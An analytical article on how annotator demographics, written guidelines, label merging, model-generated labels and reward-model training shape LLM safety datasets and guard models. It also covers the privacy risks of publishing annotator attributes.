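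| WildGuardMix, training | Mostly GPT-4 | Not applicable to model labels | 1 |
| WildGuardMix, test | Three crowdworkers per item | Screening criteria | 1 |
| Aegis | Human annotators | No attributes in the file | 2 |
| ToxicChat | Four researchers or automatic tools | Whether a person labelled the row | 1 |

None of these datasets reaches level 4, so nobody can use them for an annotator-group audit.

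These datasets also share many prompts. Ji and colleagues took most of their questions from Anthropic's red-team data and a Chinese safety dataset. According to Rao and colleagues, Aegis uses prompts from HH-RLHF, Meta's Llama Guard model was trained on prompts from the red-team data, and WildGuardMix includes samples from both sources. About 50 workers carried out roughly 80% of the attacks in Anthropic's red-team data, or more than 600 each. What these workers thought to ask a chatbot in 2021 and 2022 therefore shaped several datasets that look independent. If they overlooked a kind of abuse that mainly affects Indonesians or disabled people, better annotators could not have added it later.

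The benchmark *PluriHarms* (January 2026) addresses another problem with the choice of texts. It argues that safety datasets contain too many clear cases, such as graphic violence and obviously harmless requests, and too few borderline ones. Demographic groups will tend to agree on clear cases, so even a level 4 dataset made up of such cases could make annotators' backgrounds seem unimportant.

### When the guidelines decide

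Better annotator data would explain only some of the labels, because written guidelines determine many of them in advance. The BeaverTails guidelines classify encouraging users to join demonstrations under violence and incitement. They treat strong political opinions as unsafe and call for neutral answers that present both sides, except on moral questions they treat as beyond dispute. They also discourage repeating some racial statistics, even accurate ones.

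Under the guidelines that Ji and colleagues published, annotators should label a reply that encourages peaceful protest as unsafe, even if they consider such protest a civic duty. Recording an annotator's politics would not reveal this disagreement with the rule, but reading the guidelines would. Because the guidelines are public, outsiders can at least object to particular rules.

The guidelines also limit how annotators rank replies by harmlessness. Each reply already has a safety label, and annotators must rank every reply labelled safe above every reply labelled unsafe. An annotator who disagrees with a label can flag it for the research team to review.

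This rule should produce high agreement on the rankings, yet annotators agreed on only 60.9% of harmlessness comparisons, compared with 81.7% of safety labels. If everyone ranked from the same safety labels, they would agree on every mixed pair, meaning one with a safe and an unsafe reply. If more than about 22% of pairs were mixed, agreement on the rest would then be below the 50% expected from coin flips. Either mixed pairs are rare, or annotators worked from different safety labels. The paper doesn't explain how it calculated the 60.9%.

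### Datasets that describe the people

Three more recent preference datasets come from participants in several countries who were asked about their backgrounds. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) created PRISM, in which participants talked to chatbots about subjects they chose and scored the replies. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) created Community Alignment, a multilingual collection of comparisons between replies. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four replies to each prompt so that the company could compare their preferences with its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave.

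| | PRISM | Community Alignment | OpenAI's collective alignment data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 | About 3,200 | About 1,000 |
| Countries | 75 | Five: Brazil, France, India, Italy and the US | 19 countries of residence |
| Attributes | Include age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion and country | Include age, gender, education, politics and country | Participants varied in age, gender, race, education and AI use |
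| Each person's judgements | Scores for replies in their own conversations | Choices between replies | Rankings, written reasons and scores for possible grading criteria |

PRISM links each score to the participant's survey answers and reports that older participants were more likely than the youngest to bring up elections. A developer who collects feedback mainly from young adults may therefore get fewer judgements on election questions, because young adults raise the topic less often. Participants started their own conversations, so PRISM generally has only one person's scores for each conversation. If older people give lower scores, they may have different standards or may have asked harder questions.

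Community Alignment reduces this problem by giving each of more than 2,500 prompts to at least ten people, though ten is still very few for comparing groups on one prompt. The paper's best-known finding, that people's preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 language models, comes from a related survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. That finding required samples from each country, but not a detailed profile attached to each judgement.

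OpenAI reports that people agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The company does not report agreement by group, so the average could hide a large difference between groups. It would still be 80% if a tenth of participants agreed with the ranker only half the time and the rest agreed about 83% of the time.

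OpenAI adopted some changes to the Model Spec as a result and rejected or postponed others. It says it focused on preferences shared across the crowd, and it acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone. This is a reasonable way to choose defaults, but it is unlikely to select a preference held strongly by one small group. Outsiders can use the published rankings to look for preferences that the company set aside.

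### From a judgement to a deployed model

A minority view can survive the collection of labels and still have almost no effect on a chatbot. To train a reward model on comparisons, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, as Ji and colleagues did:

probability of preferring reply X to reply Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

Suppose 80% of annotators belong to group A and 20% to group B. Group A prefers X to Y 70% of the time, and group B only 20%. Overall, X wins 60% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the formula puts its score 0.41 points above Y's. Without group B the gap would have been 0.85, but nobody can detect group B's influence from the scores alone.

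The influence mostly disappears when a developer uses the scores to select replies. In one of Anthropic's methods (Ganguli et al.), a chatbot generates 16 replies and the preference model picks the two least harmful. If eight replies resemble X, eight resemble Y, and the X-like ones all score slightly higher, both selected replies will resemble X.

RLHF has a similar effect. Developers usually apply a penalty, weighted by β, when the chatbot moves too far from its original behaviour. In theory, training then multiplies the original odds of X against Y by e^(score gap/β). Starting from even odds, with a gap of 0.41 and a β of 0.1, the trained chatbot would choose X about 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this, but the calculation shows how a 60-40 split of opinion can produce nearly uniform behaviour.

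In guard models, the loss often happens earlier, when developers merge the labels. Suppose 80% of group B and 30% of group A would call a reply unsafe, or 40% of the whole pool. A majority of three randomly chosen annotators will then call it unsafe about 35% of the time. A guard model that learns this rate from similar examples, and flags only replies whose predicted probability of being unsafe is above 50%, will not flag this kind of reply, although most of group B would.

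*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of the hate-speech dataset HateXplain, suggests that reward models and safety classifiers may become overconfident on divisive inputs. The study presents this as a hypothesis, since it tested only hate-speech labels. HateXplain also has only three annotators per post, too few to distinguish a minority view from a mistake.

Developers can change the result again after labelling by deciding how a model treats texts that annotators were unsure about. Aegis annotators could mark ambiguous texts "needs caution", and NVIDIA released a strict guard model that treats these texts as harmful and a permissive one that treats them as harmless. On the WildGuardMix test set, the strict model had a higher F1 score on prompts (78.5 against 71.5), and the permissive model had a higher score on replies (56.4 against 49.1).

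Published scores are consistent with guard models learning the standards of particular datasets. When Rao and colleagues compared several tools on several benchmarks, three ranked first on a benchmark from their own developers but did much worse on the WildGuardMix test set.

| Tool | Task | F1 on its developers' benchmark | F1 on WildGuardMix test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | Harmful prompts | 79.0 | 12.1 |
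| BeaverDam, trained on BeaverTails | Harmful replies | 89.9 | 63.4 |
| HarmBench classifier, Mistral version | Harmful replies | 87.0 | 60.1 |

Different standards are only part of the explanation. The WildGuardMix test set includes many disguised harmful requests, which some older tools were not designed to recognize, and BeaverDam was trained on texts like those in its own benchmark.

Outsiders can inspect some of these steps much more easily than others:

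| Step | How a group's view can be lost | What an outsider can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and screening | Few members take part, or a test excludes people who disagree | Only what the developers report |
| Guidelines | A rule overrides annotators' own views | The rules, if the developers publish them |
| Merging | Other annotators outvote the group | Individual judgements, if the developers release them |
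| Training a reward or guard model | The model learns one standard for everyone | The model, if the developers release it |
| Optimization or threshold | A small majority preference decides nearly every case | Usually little for commercial chatbots |
| Deployed behaviour | The group's preferred response rarely appears | The chatbot's replies, but not the reason for them |

Anthropic published its red-team transcripts and the preference model's harmlessness scores for them, but not the model itself. Only three of the 11 moderation tools that Rao and colleagues compared in 2024 (WildGuard, BeaverDam and Aegis-Guard) had both public weights and public training data. Outsiders can audit published data directly, as Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues did with HH-RLHF in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2025). But an auditor who finds that a chatbot's replies fit one group badly usually can't trace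 the problem to a particular step. Bai and colleagues complained in 2022 that private companies make decisions about such data opaquely, and suggested that an independent organization create the data with wider public involvement.

### What merging does to safety labels

*There are no solutions, only trade-offs* (Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2024) studied merging labels in safety datasets with several labels per item and demographically diverse annotators. It found that the labels contradict one another and that existing ways of reconciling them do not remove the contradictions. Labels also varied with combinations of annotators' demographic attributes, and merging erased these differences.

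They recommend borrowing measures from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. The choice of measure can change which labelling rule a developer picks. Suppose group A is 80% of the population and group B is the other 20%. One rule matches group A's views 90% of the time and group B's 40% of the time, while a second matches them 80% and 70% of the time. Across the whole population, the first rule matches people's views 80% of the time and the second 78%, so a developer who maximizes the average will choose the first, even though it fits group B much worse. A developer who wants to do as well as possible for the worst-served group will choose the second. Level 4 data can be used to measure this trade-off, but not to determine which rule is right.

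Oesterling and colleagues studied the safety rules that DICES annotators seemed to follow. Most demographic groups had rules that flagged some conversations the majority considered safe. To include minority views without a vote, the researchers suggest adding these rules to the majority's, so that the combined model flags whatever any group considers harmful.

Their method is biased towards flagging because its rules can only make a conversation count as more unsafe. It would help a group that notices a threat others overlook, but not one whose harmless speech the majority misreads, such as Black users whose ordinary expressions a classifier flags as offensive. Those users need the model to flag less. The extra flags also add up. If ten groups each contribute rules that flag a different 2% of conversations, the model flags another 20% of all conversations, most of which nine of the ten groups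 may consider safe.

### When a model supplies the labels

WildGuardMix is a well-documented example of a dataset with labels from language models. GPT-4 labelled the synthetic items, and OpenAI's Moderation API labelled 1,888 prompts from real users. Rao and colleagues then asked people to check 500 of the items GPT-4 had labelled. GPT-4 matched the annotators' majority on 92% of labels for harmful prompts, 95% for refusals and 82% for harmful replies.

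If the 82% agreement between GPT-4 and the annotators holds for all 37,976 prompt-reply pairs in the training data, most annotators would reject the harmfulness label on about 6,800 of them. GPT-4 may be right in some of these cases, and the annotators didn't always agree with one another. The researchers had also screened for annotators who agreed with them, so a more varied pool might have disagreed with GPT-4 more often.

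Model labels are cheap, and using them means fewer people have to read disturbing texts. Models can also be more consistent than people. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time. But a model can be consistently wrong about a group. A majority vote among three answers from the same model does little to correct this, because the answers mostly repeat one view, whereas three people chosen at random may have different views of a text.

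GPT-4 has no age, race or country to record, but its labels still reflect some views more than others. In their published prompt, Rao and colleagues ask GPT-4 whether a request should be answered "according to reasonable AI assistant policies". What counts as reasonable then depends on GPT-4's training and on earlier human judgements that its developer has not published in full. A company that replaces its annotators with GPT-4 therefore still relies on human annotators whom it did not choose and can't describe.

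Model labels can also influence the human labels used to check them. After the annotators had voted on the WildGuardMix test set, the researchers ran GPT-4 on it and re-examined the items where its answer differed from the majority's. This is a sensible way to find careless mistakes, but because the labels are binary, every correction changes a label to GPT-4's answer, and mistakes that GPT-4 shares with the annotators go unexamined. The researchers also used this set to test both GPT-4 and WildGuard, which had learned from GPT-4's labels. The paper doesn't report how many labels changed, so readers can't tell how much this helped either model.

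Dataset makers who use model labels can still document where the labels came from by recording the model's exact version, the full prompt, any written policy and, as in ToxicChat, whether a model or a person labelled each row. Others can then repeat the labelling, at least while the model remains available, but they can't tell from these details whose views the model reproduces. To find out, researchers need to compare the model's labels with those of people whose backgrounds they know, as several teams have tried to do with DICES. Asking the model to answer as a member of a particular group doesn't replace this comparison, because those answers would need the same check.

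## Whether demographic attributes explain how people judge

An annotator-group audit can detect unfairness only if groups of annotators judge texts differently. Several teams have measured such differences between group averages. Others have found that demographic attributes do little to predict an individual annotator's answers. Both findings can be true, and which one matters depends on how the attributes are used.

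### Group averages in a representative sample

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presents POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people. Pei and Jurgens recruited them through Prolific, which can supply samples matching the US population by sex, age and race. Each annotator did one of four tasks: rating how offensive Reddit comments were, rating how polite emails were, rewriting emails to be more polite, or answering questions about a passage. Only 262 people rated offensiveness. They each judged about 50 comments on a scale from 1 to 5, and each of the 1,500 comments received 8.7 ratings on average.

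Pei and Jurgens estimated how each attribute changes the rating of the same comment, holding the others constant.

| Annotators | Compared with | Difference in offensiveness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Black | White | +0.29 |
| Asian | White | +0.10 |
| Hispanic or Latino | White | −0.30 |
| Aged 60 to 64 | Youngest group | +0.31 |
| Aged 25 to 29 | Youngest group | −0.19 |
| Non-binary people | Men | −0.24 |
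| Women | Men | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Graduate degree | High school | +0.05 (not significant) |

These differences are modest on a scale that spans four points, and less certain than the published p-values suggest. The model accounts for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some annotators being stricter than others. It therefore treats one person's 50 ratings as 50 independent opinions. A rough correction is:

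true standard error ≈ published standard error × √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of ratings per annotator, and ρ is the share of the remaining variation that comes from stable differences between annotators. If ρ is 0.2, the standard errors should be about 3.3 times as large. Of the differences in the table, only the gap between Black and White annotators would still be significant. A ρ of 0.2 is not extreme, since individual differences accounted for a larger share of the variance in D3CODE.

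Representative sampling also leaves few people in small groups. POPQUORN has about 30 Black and 20 Asian annotators for offensiveness. The DICES-350 team recruited similar numbers with less than half as many annotators in total by balancing the groups.

Black annotators also gave higher politeness ratings. Both results could come from a habit of choosing higher numbers or from real differences in how people read comments and emails. College graduates gave politeness ratings 0.15 points lower than people with a high-school degree, but education did not matter for offensiveness ratings.

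Pei and Jurgens also compared their annotators' ratings with the Reddit comments' original scores. White annotators' average ratings correlated with the original scores at 0.66, and those of Black and Asian annotators at about 0.4. They infer that the original annotators were probably mostly White. But group size could account for most of the gap. A typical comment had nearly seven ratings from White annotators and about one from a Black annotator, and an average of seven ratings is much less noisy than a single one. Suppose all groups hold the same views and any two people's ratings correlate at 0.29, roughly the agreement in this dataset. If an average of seven ratings then correlates with the original scores at 0.66, a single rating would correlate with them at only 0.41.

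### Measuring beliefs as well as identity

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked why demographic groups judge posts differently. They had 641 people in the United States rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts, of which five had anti-Black content, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords. The participants then answered questions about their identity and seven attitudes, including empathy, traditionalism, support for unrestricted speech and racist beliefs. The scale for racist beliefs measured denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

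The next table shows which attributes correlated with higher or lower offensiveness ratings for the anti-Black posts. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that the attribute accounts for. Sap and colleagues reported the gaps for race and gender in standard deviations (0.30 and 0.32), which can be converted to correlations using the group sizes.

| Annotator attribute | Direction of ratings | Share of variation between annotators |
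|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Lower | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | Higher | 20% |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | Lower | 16% |
| Conservative politics | Lower | 14% |
| Being a woman | Higher | About 2% |
| Being Black | Higher | About 1% |

Beliefs were clearly better predictors than race or gender, but some of the belief scales cover nearly the same opinions as the posts. In one post, the writer asks why there is no white history month. Someone who thinks minorities get unfair advantages will tend to agree with that post and probably won't call it offensive. In such cases, the correlation shows that people's answers are consistent, but it doesn't explain where their judgements come from.

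The results for African American English are much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. No attribute, including whether annotators were Black or White, was significantly associated with how offensive they found posts in African American English. Annotators' racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.09 with rating these posts as racist, and so accounted for under 1% of the variation in those ratings.

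In a second study, which more closely resembled an ordinary labelling project, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. People with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. Sap and colleagues report no significant association between ratings of these posts and annotators' race, gender or politics. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive, though some of these posts also contained vulgar words or slurs.

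Conservatives were thus less offended by some texts and more offended by others. In the first study they also rated swearing as more offensive. These opposite tendencies can cancel out in a mixed dataset, which may be why Kumar and colleagues found almost no overall difference between conservatives and liberals. An audit that reports one average per group would miss both tendencies, so auditors need to know what kind of text each group judged as well as who the annotators were.

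Sap and colleagues also tested whose ratings Perspective's scores resemble. For anti-Black posts, the scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people with more racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of people with less racist beliefs, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.056). For posts in African American English, the correlation was clearly higher with women's ratings than with men's, by 0.22. It was also 0.08 higher with White annotators' ratings than with Black annotators', but that difference was not significant (p = 0.07).

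Sap and colleagues interpret the first result as a sign that Perspective underestimates anti-Black toxicity the way people with racist beliefs do. A correlation cannot show this, because it does not depend on whether scores are too high or too low overall. If people with less racist beliefs rated nearly all the posts as very racist, their ratings would vary little, and almost any system's scores would correlate weakly with them. Sap and colleagues call the test a pilot. An auditor following it up should also compare how many posts the system misses by each group's standard.

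Despite these problems, the study gives good reason to record relevant beliefs alongside demographics. This need not take long, since the second study used a single question for each attitude.

### Predicting a person from a group average

The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring something about an individual from their group's average. White annotators may be more likely on average to flag African American English, but this does not mean that a particular White annotator will.

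A real group difference can be useless for prediction. Suppose 100 LGBTQ+ people and 100 other people judge a comment, and 35 of the first group and 25 of the second call it toxic, which is roughly the gap that Kumar and colleagues found. The best guess for every person is "not toxic", so knowing each person's group changes none of the 200 guesses, and 140 are right either way. Group membership accounts for only about 1% of the variation in answers.

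The difference still matters to an auditor. A system that leaves the comment online goes against the judgement of 35 LGBTQ+ people and 25 others. If the same happens with thousands of comments, LGBTQ+ users will see comments they consider toxic 40% more often than other users do. To find this out, the auditor needs each group's average but does not need to predict any individual's answer.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics help predict individual annotators' toxicity ratings. They used a sample of the data from Kumar and colleagues, with 111,780 ratings by 5,002 annotators. Their basic model had a shared component that processed the text and a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. A second model added layers shared by everyone in the same demographic group. A third model, the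 control, had the same layers as the second but assigned annotators to groups at random.

The table shows the results for gender as macro F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for "toxic" and "not toxic".

| Annotators | Individual layers only | With gender layers | With random group layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

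None of the differences between models was significant, including those between models that used real demographic groups and models that used random ones. The same was true for age, education and sexual orientation.

All three models were trained on each person's own labels, about 22 per person before the researchers set some aside for testing. The experiment therefore shows that gender adds little once a model is trained on a person's labels, but not that gender has no influence. The researchers also tested only one attribute at a time and left out some of the strongest predictors in the same dataset, such as the importance of religion and experience of harassment.

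Orlikowski and colleagues report that 70% of the ratings were "toxic", meaning at least "moderately toxic". That seems too high, because in the original study only about half of the comments with the highest Perspective scores had a median rating of at least "moderately toxic". The two labels may have been swapped. A swap would not affect the comparison between models, because macro F1 gives both labels equal weight.

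### What models learn from a demographic profile

Two years later, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested combinations of attributes with a larger model. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Meta's open language model, to predict individual annotators' labels in five datasets. The offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN and the chatbot conversations in DICES-350 concern safety, while the other three datasets cover politeness, sentiment and how intimate a tweet sounds. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographic attributes (age, gender, race and education), an anonymous identifier, or both.

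For new texts judged by annotators the model had seen in training, demographic attributes improved predictions, and the annotator's identifier improved them more. Giving the model both was no better than giving it the identifier alone. Even the best scores were moderate, with a macro F1 of about 0.5 at most. For new annotators, neither the attributes nor the identifier helped much.

The researchers found a likely reason by comparing annotators who had a unique demographic profile with those who shared theirs with many others. Attributes mainly improved predictions for annotators with unique profiles. If only one annotator is a Black man aged 30 to 34 with a graduate degree, those attributes identify him, and the model can learn his rating habits without learning anything about how Black men in general judge.

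The DICES results should be read with more caution. According to the main text, the experiments used the 104 annotators who remained after quality filtering, but the appendix counts add up to all 123. If the experiments included the 19 flagged annotators, the identifier had an unfair advantage, because a model given the identifier can very easily predict the answers of someone who gave every conversation the same label.

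The poor results for new annotators also have more than one possible cause. The model learned from only 86 people in the DICES data and 183 in the offensiveness data, too few to learn much about small groups. However, attributes did not help much in the sentiment data either, where it learned from 1,036 people. Small differences between groups are also hard to detect with a score that counts only the model's top prediction, as in the example with 35 and 25 votes. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the effects of attributes may simply be small. They cite Hu and Collier (2024), who found that annotator characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in each of several datasets.

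Other results conflict with theirs. Fleisig and colleagues (2023), whom they also cite, found that demographics improved predictions compared with using the text alone, while identifiers made them worse. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2025) reports that mentioning gender, race or age in a prompt noticeably changed the labels that language models gave to POPQUORN texts. This does not show that the new labels are closer to those of real people who fit the description.

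Annotator-level labels with anonymous identifiers (level 3) therefore seem to provide most of the benefit for a developer who wants to predict how known annotators will judge new texts. In the 2025 experiments, models with identifiers also came closest to matching the spread of opinions on divisive texts. But a developer who finds that a system works badly for annotator 72 still needs demographic attributes to learn whether it also works badly for people like annotator 72.

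### Effects that appear in one dataset and not in another

Biester and colleagues (2022) compared men's and women's labels on four tasks and, as Orlikowski and colleagues report, found no significant differences. According to Xu and Jurgens, the tasks included word similarity, sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Men and women have little reason to disagree about whether "car" and "truck" are similar, so this result doesn't show whether gender affects hate-speech labels. It is still a good argument against routinely recording gender and then assuming that it explains any disagreement.

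Gender seems to affect ratings of particular kinds of text more than ratings of toxicity in general. Men and women gave almost the same average ratings in POPQUORN, in the Wikipedia toxicity data and in Kumar and colleagues' data. Sap and colleagues did find a gender difference, but for posts chosen for their anti-Black content.

Studies disagree about which demographic groups' judgments language models match most closely. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier work that found models closest to White annotators, to women or to Asian Americans, depending on the dataset and method. It compares GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with human annotators on five datasets of offensive or hateful language, containing 219,359 annotations. The models' labels correlated more strongly with women's in four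 datasets and with men's in the fifth. They were closer to Hispanic annotators' labels than to White annotators' in one dataset, and closer to White annotators' in two others. Only the gap between White and Black annotators had the same direction in all five.

| Dataset | GPT-4o mini and White annotators | GPT-4o mini and Black annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.80 | 0.72 |
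| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| NLPositionality | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| POPQUORN | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.59 | 0.45 |

These correlations have the same weakness as those in POPQUORN, because White annotators were the largest group in every dataset. In Sap and colleagues' data, most posts had four White annotators and two Black ones. If any two annotators' ratings correlated at 0.4 to 0.5, the difference in group size alone would lower a correlation of 0.80 to between 0.71 and 0.73, about what Alipour and colleagues found.

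In their second analysis, they avoid this problem by testing whether a model gave exactly the same label as each annotator. A small racial gap remained after all their controls, with the odds of a match about 11% lower for Black annotators than for White ones. If a model matches 60% of White annotators' labels, it would match about 57% of otherwise similar Black annotators' labels.

Gender, race and the choice of dataset together explained very little of whether the labels matched (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no explanatory power). Alipour and colleagues then added the annotator's label and three possible confounders (factors that might create or hide a demographic effect), and the pseudo-R² rose to 0.213. The confounders were how much annotators disagreed about the text, how strict an annotator was compared with others, and how closely the annotator agreed with people of the same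 gender or ethnicity.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of the confounders, because the researchers calculated all of them from the labels they were trying to match. For instance, when everyone gives a text the same label, a model that matches one annotator matches all of them, so low disagreement is bound to predict success. The only Black annotator of a text also counts as agreeing perfectly with its Black annotators, because there are no others to disagree with.

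Controlling for annotator strictness can also remove the gap between groups that an audit is meant to find, as with the adjusted scores in Measuring Hate Speech. The adjustment is useful for studying whether race matters beyond strictness, but an auditor who wants to know how well a system serves Black users should report the unadjusted gap first.

The inconsistent results are still a good reason not to generalize from a single dataset. Each project recruits different people and shows them different texts, so a group that appears strict in one dataset may just have rated more offensive comments. An auditor can reduce this risk by comparing groups on the same texts and repeating the comparison on a second dataset.

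### If a policy fixes the right label

Some people would object to this whole line of research. Under prescriptive annotation, which Röttger and colleagues distinguish from asking annotators for their opinions, a difference between groups may be nothing more than a mistake. Röttger and colleagues do not go as far as the following argument, but a company that only wants its rules enforced could make it:

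1. A written policy determines the correct label for each text.
2. The company pays annotators to apply that policy, whatever they think of it.
3. If two groups label the same text differently, at least one of them has therefore made mistakes.
4. The company should remove mistakes with clearer guidelines and better training, so it has no need to preserve group differences or record who the annotators were.

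Much of this is reasonable. A platform cannot enforce a different standard for each annotator, and the experiment by Röttger and colleagues showed that detailed guidelines reduce disagreement. Some group differences are also mostly not differences of opinion. In POPQUORN's reading task, graduates scored higher than people with a high-school degree, but the correct answers are the same for both groups.

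But a policy rarely determines the label for every text. Röttger and colleagues point out that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. If a rule prohibits "demeaning" language but doesn't address a particular joke, annotators have to decide whether the joke is demeaning. Two groups can then disagree while both follow the rule. The company can settle the case by adding a sentence to the guidelines, but that requires choosing whose interpretation to adopt.

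Röttger and colleagues warn that the people who write the policy can disregard minority beliefs if marginalized people have no part in writing it. Perfectly trained annotators would all apply the policy in the same way, so their labels would show no group differences even if many users found the rule unfair. To detect this, the company has to ask people for their own views in a separate descriptive study and record enough about them to see who objects.

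Even when the policy is clear, the company has to know which labels are wrong before it can train annotators to avoid those mistakes. Suppose a policy allows a reclaimed slur in friendly conversation. One annotator in ten knows the dialect and wrongly flags only 5% of such posts, while the others wrongly flag 80%. The majority of five randomly chosen annotators would be wrong about 87% of the time. A quality check that compares annotators with the majority would mark as unreliable the annotators who understand the posts, and retraining them to match the majority would make the dataset worse.

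If the company recorded which annotators know the dialect, it could see that the dissenters share that knowledge and ask an expert to recheck those posts. Race would be a poor substitute, since Sap and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and White annotators on African American English. Dataset makers could instead ask annotators directly how familiar they are with the dialect.

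An independent expert who understands the dialect and has time to check enough posts could also find these mistakes without knowing anything about the annotators. But official answers can be wrong too. Pei and Jurgens examined 50 reading questions on which annotators' answers had not fully matched the official ones, and found that in eight the annotators were right and the official answer was wrong.

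The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat every group difference as a vote on what the label should be, but it doesn't justify leaving attributes unrecorded. A company needs them to find out whose mistakes its training removes and whose objections its policy overrides. There is little research to guide what the company should do about those objections. Xu and Jurgens find that most fairness evaluations in this field describe how well models perform for different groups without specifying which differences are unacceptable.

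## Privacy, consent and law as reasons to withhold annotator data

A company or research team that records annotator attributes may have good reasons not to publish them. A file that links annotators' religion, politics and sexual orientation to their opinions on hateful posts can harm those annotators if a reader identifies them. Prabhakaran and colleagues urge dataset makers to release attributes, but only "when viable to do so responsibly".

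### Recognising people without their names

A combination of ordinary facts can single out an annotator even in a dataset without names. Suppose a dataset has 17,280 annotators, as many as the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, and describes them by five age bands, three genders, six racial groups, five education levels, four political positions and three sexual orientations. These categories form 5 × 3 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 5,400 possible profiles, which leaves about three annotators per profile. Even if annotators fell into the profiles at random, about 700 would be the only person in theirs. People in small groups are much more exposed. If 1% of the annotators are non-binary, about 170 people are spread over 1,800 possible profiles, and most will probably be the only person in theirs.

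The real toxicity data also include annotators' experiences and opinions. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, found that fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers matched more than one annotator. Their copy of the data had no annotator identifiers, but the answers were distinctive enough to serve as identifiers. Deleting the identifier column therefore hides very little if the dataset keeps a detailed profile of each annotator.

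A unique profile does not reveal a name by itself. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, and the average profile in the example fits about 48,000 of them, so a stranger could not tell which one took part. The risk is much greater if the person searching already knows that someone took part, as a partner, colleague or employer might. In Kumar and colleagues' dataset, also knowing one comment that the person rated usually narrows the search to five profiles, because the same five people rated each block of 20 comments. Knowing one conversation would not help in DICES-350, because everyone judged every conversation.

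Annotators are easiest to identify when the team is small. ToxiREX has three annotators per language and lists their politics, religion and sexual orientation. Someone who knows that a colleague worked on one of the languages has a one-in-three chance of picking that colleague's row at random.

Platform identifiers create another risk. Each Mechanical Turk worker has a permanent identifier that everyone who hires them can see. In 2013, Matthew Lease and colleagues showed that these identifiers also led to public Amazon profile pages, some of which gave the worker's real name. Even without such a page, a reader could use an identifier that appears in two datasets to link a worker's answer about religion in one to their answer about politics in the other. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives a similar example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026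 on Anonymisation* (2026). An advertising company that never receives names can still single people out if several websites send it the same pseudonym for each user. Dataset makers can easily avoid this by giving every annotator a new random number in each dataset.

### k-anonymity and its cost to an audit

A common way to measure this kind of exposure is k-anonymity. A file is k-anonymous if at least k people share every combination of attributes that an outsider might know:

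k = number of people in the smallest occupied profile

If k is 1, at least one person has a unique profile. If k is 10, an outsider who knows all of someone's attributes still can't narrow the search to fewer than ten people.

Dataset makers raise k by merging categories or dropping attributes, which quickly removes the groups an audit needs. A group of n people can have at most n/k different profiles. If k is 10, the 170 non-binary annotators in the example could have at most 17 profiles, although the other five attributes allow 1,800. The dataset maker would have to delete most of the information about them or merge them with another gender.

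DICES-350 shows the same conflict. Among the 104 annotators who passed the quality checks, race and gender alone give a k of 4, because there are only four multiracial women. Adding age lowers k to 2 or less, since only two annotators are White Millennials. To reach a k of 10, the team would have had to merge the nine White men with another group, which would have made the GRASP study's firmest finding, about those nine men, impossible to reach from the released data.

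k-anonymity also has a gap. If ten annotators share a profile and all ten say they have been harassed online, a reader who knows that a neighbour has this profile learns about the harassment without finding the neighbour's row.

### What annotators risk and what they should agree to

Being identified is more dangerous for people who label hateful content than for people who answer a survey about shopping. If a profile shows that an annotator is Jewish and called a white-supremacist post hateful, people who write such posts could target her. An annotator who called a racist joke harmless could get into trouble at work. Fleisig and colleagues point out that in countries where a group faces serious persecution, its members may not be able to identify themselves and label data safely. An auditor would then have no labels from the people a moderation system most needs to protect.

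Annotators who agree to answer a questionnaire have not necessarily agreed to have their answers published. The DICES annotators, for example, signed a consent form for the collection of their detailed demographics. To give informed consent to publication, annotators need to know which answers will appear next to their labels, who can download the file and what users may do with it, including training models to predict how people like them judge. They also need to know that if they withdraw, the dataset maker can delete their row from the official file but not from copies that others have already downloaded. Because many annotators rely on the income, their pay should not depend on whether they answer personal questions.

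Dataset makers can ask annotators separately for permission to publish their data and permission to share it with approved researchers. This respects annotators' choices, but it can distort the published data. If 40% of LGBTQ+ annotators refuse publication and 10% of other annotators do, the public file underrepresents LGBTQ+ people, and those who remain may be less worried about harassment than those who refused.

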